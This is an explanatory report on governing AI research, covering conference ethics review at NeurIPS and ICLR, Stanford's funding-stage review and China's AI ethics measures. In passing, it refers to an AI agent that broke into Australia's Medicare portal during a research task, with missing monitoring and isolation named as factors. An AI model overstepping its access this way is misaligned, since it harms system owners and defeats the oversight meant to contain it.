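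Existing professions can adapt their rules to AI without creating a new licence. The Institution of Civil Engineers in Britain revised its conduct code in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI (ICE, 2026). Such revisions help when engineers use AI to design a bridge, but most people who train frontier models don't belong to an institution of this kind.

A narrower rule would cover a few positions instead of a whole occupation. Since 2016, large British banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each important area of business, and regulators can fine or ban that person for serious failures. A similar rule could require an AI developer to name the engineer responsible for isolating its test environments, and to get her signature before testing a hacking agent. In the hypothetical accident, she would have had to check for both the open connection and the missing monitoring.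 She would also need the power to stop the test and protection from dismissal, because otherwise the company could appoint someone who always signs.

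## Ethics review at machine learning conferences

Conferences publish most of the influential papers in machine learning, and universities and companies look at those papers when they hire. A researcher who breaks a leading conference's rules can therefore lose a publication she needs for her career. By contrast, an engineer who ignores ACM's code of ethics risks little, because few employers ask whether she is an ACM member.

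The three main general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers at each can put an ethics flag on a submission if it raises an ethical concern. NeurIPS has published the most about how it handles flagged submissions.

### From a flag to a decision

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook sets out the current ethics review procedure, which could apply, for example, to a submitted paper about an AI agent that finds security flaws in websites.

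1. The authors fill in a checklist. They must state, among other things, whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics and whether the paper discusses possible harm to society.
2. Several reviewers assess the paper. One of them fears that criminals could use the agent, so she selects "safety and security" from a list of eight kinds of major concern.
3. Ethics reviewers, who are volunteers with relevant expertise, comment on the risk. They might recommend that the authors give the agent only to vetted security teams.
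4. The authors read these comments and can reply, but they can't submit a revised paper at this stage.
5. The area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the comments along with the scientific reviews and makes a decision with a more senior colleague.

Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection for the whole conference, can reject one on ethical grounds however good the science is. A reviewer who sees an obvious breach, such as a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, should report it to the area chair instead of asking for an ethics review.

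In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) gave ethics reviewers two weeks in July to review up to five papers each in the main round. It describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. When it has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. But it can also investigate a breach after publication, revoke the paper's published status and inform the authors' institutions.

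The checklist is easy to satisfy. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of whether research results are reproducible, justifies its answer about the Code with a single sentence stating that the authors have reviewed and followed it. That is probably true, but someone who had never read the Code could write the same sentence.

### From impact statements to a Code of Ethics

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the possible harms of their work as well as the benefits. NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its positive and negative broader impacts. Reviewers could also send a paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, the conference's communications chair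 said that a flagged paper would also need a positive assessment from that group. This would have amounted to giving ethics reviewers a veto, which they no longer have.

NeurIPS confused people by saying on one page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, and on another that it might reject papers for ethical reasons. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, call this a conflict. The two rules are compatible, because the quality of an impact statement is separate from whether the project is harmful, but NeurIPS did not explain that clearly.

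The 2020 chairs recruited 22 ethics reviewers and sent them only the 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, according to their account quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. Some authors had to rewrite their impact statements, and others to remove problematic datasets. The remaining two papers presumably needed no changes.

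The blog's author could not tell what criteria had led to the four rejections. The reasons could have been good ones, such as a breach of professional ethics or biased data, but the author saw a fine line between rejecting papers on those grounds and rejecting them out of dislike for their results or questions. Publishing an anonymised reason for each rejection would have answered much of this objection.

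In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with the checklist, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. Authors could discuss harm anywhere in the paper, and many stopped discussing it. About 90% of papers accepted in 2020 had contained a real attempt at a statement, but Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of societal impact in only 33% of those accepted in 2021. Their search for key phrases could have missed some discussions, but not enough to explain the drop.

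That year NeurIPS also began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if it had no chance of acceptance, so that all authors could learn from the comments. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, call the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". (Samy Bengio is Yoshua Bengio's brother.)

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023, after several years of work. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Samy Bengio, Luccioni and Raji present it as a first version that will change with the technology. Some of its rules are firm. For example, researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, and NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. For most wider harms, however, authors only have to consider or communicate the risk. The Code covers misuse and serious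 accidents but does not mention loss of human control over AI systems.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 9,000 | 13 reached ethics reviewers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions and later confirmed |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (an earlier report gave 500) | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 papers on datasets |
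| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | None |

The figures for 2021 leave out a separate track for papers on datasets, where reviewers flagged ten papers and the chairs rejected one partly for ethical reasons. The last two rows include that track. In those rows, the earlier count and the outcomes for 2022 come from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), and the other figures come from NeurIPS (2023).

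Ethics reviewers looked at about 20 times as many papers in 2021 as in 2020, yet the main track had fewer rejections. The result was similar at NAACL, a conference on language technology, where the chairs accepted seven papers on conditions in 2021 and later rejected one of them, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). If ethics review has much effect on research, that effect must come mostly from advice and conditions.

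### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020. The average statement was 169 words long. Around 10% of papers effectively had no statement, only a phrase like "not applicable". NeurIPS had allowed this for very theoretical work, and it appeared in a quarter of the papers on theory, compared with 2% of those on applications.

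Authors wrote more about benefits than about harm. On average, a statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Counting words is crude, since "this has no negative effects" counts as negative, but Nanayakkara and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read 300 statements. Some authors mentioned only benefits, while others added a brief warning at the end.

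Efficiency was the most common of the themes they counted, appearing in 30% of the statements. Bias appeared in 24%, robustness or reliability in 21%, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs in only 6%. Because researchers already aim for efficiency and robustness, many authors were restating the technical merits of their work. Some did connect those merits to social effects, pointing out for instance that cheaper computation also makes surveillance cheaper.

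Authors also tended to assign responsibility for harm to others. In the 231 statements from 2021 that Liu and colleagues examined, 14% of authors blamed potential harm on malicious users, and others left the problem to practitioners or future research. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five papers (2%) had put one into practice.

The exercise had some value, because some authors investigated the risks of their work thoroughly even though the requirement was new and the guidance was thin. But in a small survey that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most authors spent less than two hours on the statement. Many wrote it last, just before a deadline, when it could seldom change the project it described.

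### How reliable a flag is

One set of reviewers may flag a paper for ethical concerns when another does not. In 2021 NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same random tenth of its submissions to see how often they would agree. Samy Bengio and colleagues compared the ethics flags on 882 of these papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

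If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22/882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three, so the committees were probably responding to something in the papers. Still, the second committee did not flag 20 of the 23 papers that the first had flagged.

Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other on about 26% of the flagged papers that received two ethics reviews. Both saw an ethical issue in 39% of these papers, and neither did in about 35%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. In 2022 the ethics chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track, and more than 112 papers had been flagged without explanation.

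Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. In both years the organisers found more of these by searching submissions for words like "surveillance" and "facial recognition". Some of the papers found in 2021 used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. An automatic search applies the same test to every paper, but it can find only problems that somebody has already thought of.

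Reviewers mostly raise concerns about fairness, data and privacy. Of the 395 main-track papers flagged in 2023, 122 were flagged for discrimination or bias, 91 for privacy and security, 83 for inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms, and 76 for harmful applications. The published categories don't separate out catastrophic misuse, so the figures can't show whether reviewers look for it.

### Following flagged papers to the next conference

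A rejected paper usually goes to another conference, where new reviewers read it. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether authors change their research between submissions. The study uses ICLR because it publishes every submission and review, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

A dataset of 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 contains 2,498 flagged papers. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags in the data, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors.

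Authors often change a paper's title or add co-authors when they resubmit it, so the researchers searched a large index of academic work using variants of the title, the authors' surnames and important terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity, kept the 601 best matches and read each pair of papers. In 446 cases, they were confident that the second paper was a resubmission of the first.

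For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They distinguished changes to the method, such as different data or experiments, from changes to procedure, such as consent or restrictions on access.

| Change related to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
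| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

The last three rows add up to 76 papers, or 17%. Their authors had, for example, added a safety evaluation, removed information that identified people, obtained consent or gone to an institutional review board. In the other 83%, authors had left the research itself unchanged.

Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it. Later versions left out some of these concessions. The researchers conclude that authors make concessions while reviewers have power over the paper and drop them once a rejection ends that power.

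The pattern is plausible, but Nishi and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 papers fit it. Agreeing with a reviewer in a reply also takes little effort. Liu and colleagues found that authors who replied to ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 always accepted at least some of their suggestions. Authors may also drop a concession for an innocent reason. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so the authors may have decided that the other reviewers, who discussed technical problems, were a better guide to what the next conference would want.

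The researchers invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and three agreed. The first described resubmissions as "mostly similar" to the originals, with an extra table or more metrics, and considered peer review mainly a filter. The third, who had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, compared review to a coin flip.

The second author accepted several concerns as fair, but thought the central criticism was about presentation and described peer review as an editorial process. Yet the team had cut the part that reviewers disliked and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, which is a considerable amount of new research.

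### What the resubmissions can establish

The study has no comparison group of papers without flags. Authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, and some would have added a safety evaluation anyway. If 10% of comparable unflagged papers had improved similarly between conferences, the flags would account for only 7 of the 17 percentage points. If the figure for unflagged papers were also 17%, the flags might have had no effect.

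Researchers should be able to compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, because flags depend so much on which reviewers a paper happens to get. Nearly every flagged paper on face generation, for example, probably has a similar one that nobody flagged. Researchers could follow both groups and see whether the flagged papers changed more.

The missing papers create uncertainty in the other direction. Nishi and colleagues traced 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, or 24%. The true share of papers with a change of method or procedure would be 4% if none of the other 1,411 changed in response to the flag, and 80% if all of them were changed or abandoned because of it. Neither extreme is realistic, since researchers abandon many projects for ordinary reasons, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on the untraced papers. The search may also have missed the most relevant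 cases, because it looked for similar titles and abstracts, and a project redesigned after an ethical objection would have been especially hard to match.

The study covers rejected papers, so it also leaves out what happened to the roughly 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Reviewers have more influence over accepted papers than over rejected ones, because a conference can make acceptance conditional on changes, as NeurIPS did for eight papers in 2021.

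Another problem is that the researchers count an unchanged paper the same way whether or not the concern was justified. Suppose that 35% of the flags were mistaken, the same share of flagged papers that both ethics reviewers agreed were flagged by mistake at NeurIPS in 2021, and that none of the mistaken flags led to a change. About 290 of the 446 flags would then have been justified, and the 76 changes would be 26% of those, which is higher than 17% but still a minority.

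The 153 papers with new wording are also hard to interpret, because new wording may be what the reviewer wanted. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021 and found that two-thirds recommended adding material to the paper, often more discussion of the risks, while only 6% recommended removing anything. If new wording counts as a response, authors responded to the concern in some way in 229 of the 446 resubmissions (51%).

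Three interviews can suggest explanations but can't show how common they are, particularly when the other 22 authors did not take part. The labels for the 446 pairs also relied on the judgment of four researchers, who met regularly to keep them consistent but did not publish how often they agreed.

The most secure finding, which needs no comparison group, is that about half of the traced papers reappeared with no visible response to the concern. Rejection therefore often fails to settle an ethical objection. It is also fairly safe to say that a flag on a rejected paper rarely leads to a visible change in the research, at least among papers that authors resubmit in recognisable form. The study can't show that ethics review as a whole has little effect, because some authors may avoid a questionable dataset from the start if they expect a reviewer to object, and their papers never get flagged.

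### Three proposed remedies

Nishi and colleagues want authors whose rejected paper had an ethics flag to tell the next conference about the flag in confidence. The authors would give the category of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the new version. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not learn about the earlier rejection.

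This addresses the main weakness. A second set of reviewers often misses what the first one flagged, so an author who resubmits a paper unchanged has a good chance of never hearing about the problem again. At present NeurIPS even tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a paper, to keep the authors anonymous.

The secrecy is important because reviewers give significantly lower scores when they know that another conference has rejected a paper, according to *Peer reviewing in ML*, a researcher's notes on a talk about NeurIPS. Mistaken flags would be a burden even if the ordinary reviewers never saw them. A conference could avoid most of that burden by passing on only flags that an ethics reviewer had confirmed.

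The extra work looks manageable. If three-quarters of ICLR's 1,100 flagged papers from 2026 went to other conferences, about 825 papers would need a second look. At five papers each, that would take 165 ethics reviewers, and NeurIPS had 396 in 2023. Getting authors to disclose honestly is harder. ICLR's reviews are public, so another conference could check an author's disclosure against them, but for most papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML, it could check only if those conferences shared their records. Authors could also avoid disclosure by submitting to a conference that doesn't ask for it.

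By the time a reviewer sees a paper, the authors have normally collected the data and finished most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper. A reviewer could then object to a plan for collecting personal data before anyone carried it out.

The argument for earlier review is strong, but conferences are poorly placed to carry it out. Organizers don't know what people are working on, and researchers often choose a conference only when a project is nearly finished. Compulsory early submission would also delay projects that might last only a few months, and some authors would worry about revealing their ideas to competitors. Universities and funders are better placed to intervene because they can learn of a project before it starts.

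Ethics reviewers need expertise that matches the papers they review, because authors dismiss criticism from people who seem not to understand their work. At NeurIPS in 2021, the pool of ethics reviewers did not match the problems that papers raised. Of the 105 reviewers, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias, which came up in 34 papers, while 13 had expertise in legal compliance, which came up in 28. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), lets a reviewer indicate which of five kinds of expertise a flagged paper needs.

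Better matching is the easiest of the three remedies and should reduce mistaken flags, but it doesn't address the loss of influence after a rejection. The author who complained that computer scientists had missed the larger picture meant reviewers in general, so recruiting better ethics reviewers might not have helped.

### Work that companies never submit

A conference can review only what authors send it. NeurIPS's rules apply to submissions and to the people who write and review them. They don't require anyone to submit a project, and they give the conference no access to a company's other research.

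At NeurIPS 2020, 39% of papers had at least one author from industry, and more than 16% had an author from Google's parent company, Alphabet. But companies choose which work to submit. A company can publish a new training technique and keep the model it trained that way private, or announce the model in a blog post and skip peer review. University researchers have less choice, because their next job may depend on the paper.

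Even when a company submits important work, the review may come too late. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, had the longest impact statement of 2020, at 4,337 words. But OpenAI had put the paper online in May 2020 and started offering access to the model in June, months before NeurIPS announced which papers it had accepted. A rejection would have denied the researchers some recognition without affecting the model's release. The conference's rules still allow authors to post a paper publicly before or during review.

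The timing of review matters even more for open-weight models. DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper about it that September. Although the reviewers could improve the paper's description of the model, it was too late for them to influence who had it.

Internal systems, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, are further out of reach. That agent was not part of any submission, so no reviewer could ask about the missing safeguards.

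Conferences could demand more from companies that want to present their work, for example by requiring a paper about one component of a frontier model to include a safety assessment of the whole model. A university group would find it hard to refuse such a condition, but a company could simply publish less. Outside researchers would then lose one of their few sources of detail about how frontier models work.

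## Ethics review before research begins, at Stanford and in China

Conferences review research when most of the work is done, but a funder or an employer can ask about possible harm before the research starts. Stanford University has done this since 2020 for some of its AI grants. China's government requires universities and companies to review AI research that poses ethical risks, under general rules from 2023 and more detailed ones from spring 2026.

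Both systems consider harm to people who take no part in the research. American institutional review boards mostly leave that harm out.

### What an institutional review board may not weigh

American review boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation that federal agencies apply to the human-subjects research they conduct or fund. Before a study begins, a board can approve it, demand changes or reject it. The board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits, including the knowledge the study may produce.

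Under the same regulation, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, people generally read this as an instruction not to review risks to society.

Suppose a team is building a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. If the team interviews 50 judges, a board will check that the judges consented and that their answers stay confidential. It should not consider whether courts that use the program would keep more poor defendants in jail. If the team uses only public court records, the research may have no human subjects in the legal sense, and the board may have nothing to review. Much AI training is like this, because developers use text and images from the web without dealing with the people who made them. The Common Rule also usually doesn't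 cover research that a company funds itself.

The limit has a sensible purpose. Under the regulation, boards should ignore effects on public policy, for example. A board that could weigh such effects might block a study of drug laws because its members disliked the likely conclusion. Stanford University accepts that the worry about overreach is reasonable, since almost every action carries some risk of harm.

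*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative* (2024) finds no well-established process for dealing with downstream harms, which people may suffer when others use published findings and tools. Microsoft's research ethics programme is an exception, because it defines human subjects broadly enough for its reviews to cover some risks to society.

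*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and similar funders word their criteria in terms of public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. Applicants who mention possible harms may lose funding to competitors who mention none.

### Stanford's condition for funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began with a failed grant application. In Stanford University's *Q&A* with the founders, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls the philosopher Debra Satz mentioning in an email that review boards focus on risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Bernstein worked with Satz, the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus to develop her remark into a procedure. Their first partner was Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI),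 which awards research grants within the university.

Researchers applying for one of these grants attach a short statement to their proposal. In it, they describe the most serious risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other countries. They also explain how they will reduce each risk and where that precaution appears in the research design.

HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and forwards only those it wants to fund. A panel of Stanford faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, anthropology and philosophy then reads the statements. In the pilot, two panellists read each proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021).

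Over one to two weeks, the panel may raise new risks, suggest collaborators or ask for stronger precautions. The researchers reply in writing, and their replies become part of the statement. The panel then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. The panel looks for reasonable precautions and does not expect researchers to remove every risk. If no feasible precaution is enough, it tells HAI that the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

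Levi calls this "more of a collaborative than a compliance model". The published procedure ends when HAI releases the money, so it includes no later check on whether researchers kept their commitments.

In one project, researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, which could help chemists avoid dangerous substances. While filling in the ethics review statement, they realised that someone could also use the algorithm to find poisons, so they promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it.

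The panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily went back to the panel, which led the review's staff to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI (2024) describes the case in a submission to NSF. An institutional review board would probably never have seen the project, because training an algorithm on chemical data involves no human participants.

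### The first-year evaluation

In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the panel's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It sent 10 of the smaller proposals back for further work and eventually supported all 35. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, unrepresentative data and dual use, meaning that a tool could be used for harm as well as good.

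The evaluators also surveyed and interviewed researchers who had gone through the process. All respondents were willing to submit future projects to it, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their research. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised by both results.

The sample was small. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the share who felt an influence, which matches 15 people out of 26. All respondents had passed HAI's merit review, so the survey left out applicants who wrote a statement but received no money. Respondents' willingness to submit again is weak evidence of approval, because refusing would mean giving up a grant.

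The evidence that the review influenced research relies on what researchers reported about their own projects. A respondent who reported a change could have meant a new experiment or an extra paragraph. The founders conducted the evaluation, and respondents may have expected to face the same panel again. An outside reader could have checked the answers by comparing each proposal with the research that followed, as Nishi and colleagues did for papers with ethics flags.

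According to the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, 67% of researchers whom the panel had asked to do further work reported an influence. If these researchers made up 29% of respondents, as they did of the teams with smaller grants, about 54% of the others also reported one. The request for further work therefore seems to have made only a modest difference. Writing the statement early, or reading the panel's first comments, may have had more effect. That would be good news for funders who lack the resources for long discussions, but the sample is too small to be sure.

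### Growth and its limits

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers. It averaged a little over 30 proposals a year, fewer than it reviewed in the first year. The proposals were worth more than $67 million in AI research funding, less than the cost of training one frontier model.

The review's staff record which risks come up in each project. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, privacy in 45%, and errors by the tool or model in 34%. These figures show how often applicants and panellists thought of each risk, not how likely the harm was. Loss of human control is not among the common risks listed, which is unsurprising for university projects that mostly build medical, educational or scientific tools.

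Misuse is a much more frequent concern at Stanford than among flagged papers at NeurIPS. This may be mainly because Stanford asks every applicant about risks to society, whereas a conference reviewer has to notice a problem unprompted.

Magnus considers scale the biggest challenge. Reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 4,000, which would require 8,000 readings by busy professors if each proposal had two readers. The European Union's research programme Horizon 2020 handled large numbers of proposals by filtering them. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that all applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and that the review covered every proposal on the main list for funding. Two or more independent experts screened the proposals that needed it, and only serious or complex cases went on to a full assessment. The checklist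 covered traditional subjects such as consent and animal experiments, as well as the possible misuse of results.

In its submission to NSF, Stanford HAI suggested adding one or two people to existing grant panels instead of setting up separate ones. Applicants would have to describe how their work might both benefit and harm society, and reviewers would judge whether the team was qualified to reduce the harm. Review through NSF would reach far more researchers than a single university can.

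Levi also hoped to transfer the process to other universities and to companies. The 2024 submission describes only reviews at Stanford, where the panel had begun to take requests from outside HAI's grant programme. The process would be harder to transfer to companies because it depends on a funder that can withhold money, and no outsider has that power over a frontier developer. A government could instead require the review by law, which is roughly what China has done.

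### China's general rules of 2023

China's *Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review (Trial)* cover all fields of science. According to the science ministry's notice, the ministry and nine other bodies issued them in autumn 2023 with the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body. The nine included a committee of the Central Military Commission.

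China's 2023 Measures require review of research on people and animals, as most countries' rules do. They also cover other research that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A Chinese committee therefore has to consider some of the effects on society that an American review board must ignore.

In China, organisations that work in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves an ethically sensitive area. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) warned companies that they might need their own committees when the rules took effect on 1 December 2023.

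### The AI measures of 2026

The industry ministry and nine other government departments adopted separate measures for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. They published the measures at the start of April, with immediate effect. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), said the measures extend and refine the existing system. The 2023 rules still apply to anything the new measures don't cover.

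Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial English translation of the final text. The measures cover AI research, development and other activities in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They set no threshold for computing power, so the amount a project uses does not by itself determine whether it is covered. The person in charge of a project must apply for review, so in practice that person is the first to judge whether the project needs it.

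Geopolitechs' introduction states that every university, research institution and company engaged in AI development must establish a committee, but the text is less sweeping. It refers back to the 2023 rule about sensitive research and allows an organisation without a committee to use an outside service centre. Local authorities and government departments can set up these centres within existing institutions.

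A committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Under the 2023 rules it has at least seven members, some from outside the organisation. At least five members must attend a full review meeting. The organisation provides staff, offices and money, and must take effective measures to let the committee work independently.

Applicants submit their research plan, including the data sources, algorithms, tests and expected users, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee examines six subjects:

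- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits reasonably balance its risks
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of data and the design of the system prevent discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", such as software that puts unreasonable pressure on delivery workers
- **Control:** whether the system can cope with extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its basic operation
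- **Transparency:** whether the developer reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks
- **Accountability:** whether logs allow someone to trace a problem to a particular stage
- **Privacy:** whether the developer protects personal data sufficiently

The questions about control come closest to addressing the danger of a system that escapes human control, but the measures don't specify a test or a pass mark. They call for technical standards to be developed, which could eventually supply both. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, written for European standards bodies, predicts that many such standards will follow.

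The time limits are more precise:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | 30 days after the committee accepts the application, with extensions for complex cases |
| Appeal by the applicant | 3 working days to appeal, then 7 working days for a new decision if the grounds are sufficient |
| Second review by outside experts | 30 days after the application for it |
| Emergency review | Generally 72 hours, or 36 hours for the first stage if outside experts must also review the project |
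| Follow-up | Generally at least every 12 months, or every 6 months for projects that need a second review |

If a project's risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members can approve it by a simplified procedure. They must send it to a full meeting if they disagree or have doubts.

### What changed from the draft

The ministry had published a draft in August 2025, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates. The final text keeps the draft's time limits but is stricter in some respects. The draft required a committee only in organisations with "the necessary prerequisites", which would have given a company an excuse for not having one. In the final version, the duty depends on the kind of research. The final version also adds privacy to the subjects of review and forbids a service centre from carrying out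 both the first and second reviews of a project.

Another change seems to weaken the review. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as intended use, but the final text requires them to assess only the risks of the "expected application". A committee can still ask about misuse when it weighs risks against benefits, but applicants no longer have to raise it. In the toxicity project at Stanford, for example, the main danger came from a use that its designers did not intend.

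The draft also required projects that needed revision to come back for another review. The final text lets a committee approve a project subject to changes. This saves time on small corrections but leaves nobody clearly responsible for checking larger ones before work begins. The two English versions are by different translators, so small differences in wording may not reflect changes in the Chinese.

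### Which projects outside experts review

Three kinds of development need a second review after the organisation's own committee has approved them:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions, life or health
- models, applications and systems able to influence public opinion, social mobilisation or social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

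These categories were already on the 2023 list of high-risk research. Most organisations apply to their provincial authorities, while large state-owned companies and institutions directly under the central government apply to the responsible department in Beijing. The authorities assemble experts to examine whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. The organisation's committee then bases its final decision on the experts' opinion.

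The list leaves out some serious dangers. Stanford's toxicity algorithm might help someone make a poison, but it would not clearly fit any of the three categories. A news app would fit the second if it could influence public opinion. Other Chinese laws control dangerous chemicals, but the AI measures would not require outside experts to examine the toxicity algorithm.

General-purpose agents are also hard to classify. Before the Medicare breach, few people would have described the agent's task, research on medical spending, as an autonomous decision in a situation with safety risks. A list based on intended uses will miss an agent that becomes dangerous during a harmless task. The EU's code of practice starts from a model's capabilities instead.

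An exemption could narrow the second review further. Public chatbots and recommendation services in China have to register with the authorities or obtain approval. If that process covers compliance with ethical requirements, the project may not need the expert review. SESEC reasonably sees this as a way to avoid duplicated work. But companies register a chatbot before launch, not before the research begins. For the best-known Chinese models, the outside check may therefore come after training, when a company has already spent most of the money.

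### Penalties and the pilot programme

The measures contain no fines of their own, so authorities have to punish violations under existing laws on science, cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The draft had named only the science law. Under that law, authorities can order corrections, take back public research money, confiscate illegal gains and, in serious cases, temporarily bar offenders from state-funded research. Losing public funds matters more to a university than to a company that relies on private investment.

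The committee or service centre can impose the most immediate sanction, which is to suspend or end a project if its risks change. Organisations must also register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform and submit annual reports, giving officials a record to check after something goes wrong, even if they never looked at the project beforehand.

In May 2026 China's industry ministry launched a pilot programme to work out how ethics review should operate in practice. It began in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The zones include Beijing and Hangzhou, where Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Xinhua, the state news agency, said the programme was needed because of risks including algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI.

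As of early December 2026, the ministry is not known to have published the number of projects that committees have reviewed, changed or refused, and no one is known to have been penalized under the measures. The measures are only eight months old, but the general rules have been in force for three years. Without such figures, nobody outside the system can tell whether committees change research or mainly produce paperwork.

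### The two systems compared

| | Stanford | China |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Proposals to participating grant programmes, mainly at HAI | AI activities with ethical risks at universities, institutes, hospitals and companies |
| Who reviews it | Stanford faculty from several disciplines | The organisation's own committee or a service centre, and outside experts for listed projects |
| What follows a refusal | The funder can withhold the grant | The project may not go ahead, and authorities can punish violations under other laws |
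| Checks after approval | None in the published procedure | Follow-up reviews, generally every 6 or 12 months |
| Main aims | To help researchers foresee and reduce harm to society | To control risks, support the AI industry and protect public order |
| Evidence of effects | A small survey, statistics on risks and individual cases | No published results known |

China's system covers far more research, including work inside companies that Stanford's review can't reach. Stanford has better evidence of what happens in a review, but that evidence is about university researchers who had already won a grant. Their cooperation doesn't show how a commercial developer would behave if a panel threatened to delay an important model.

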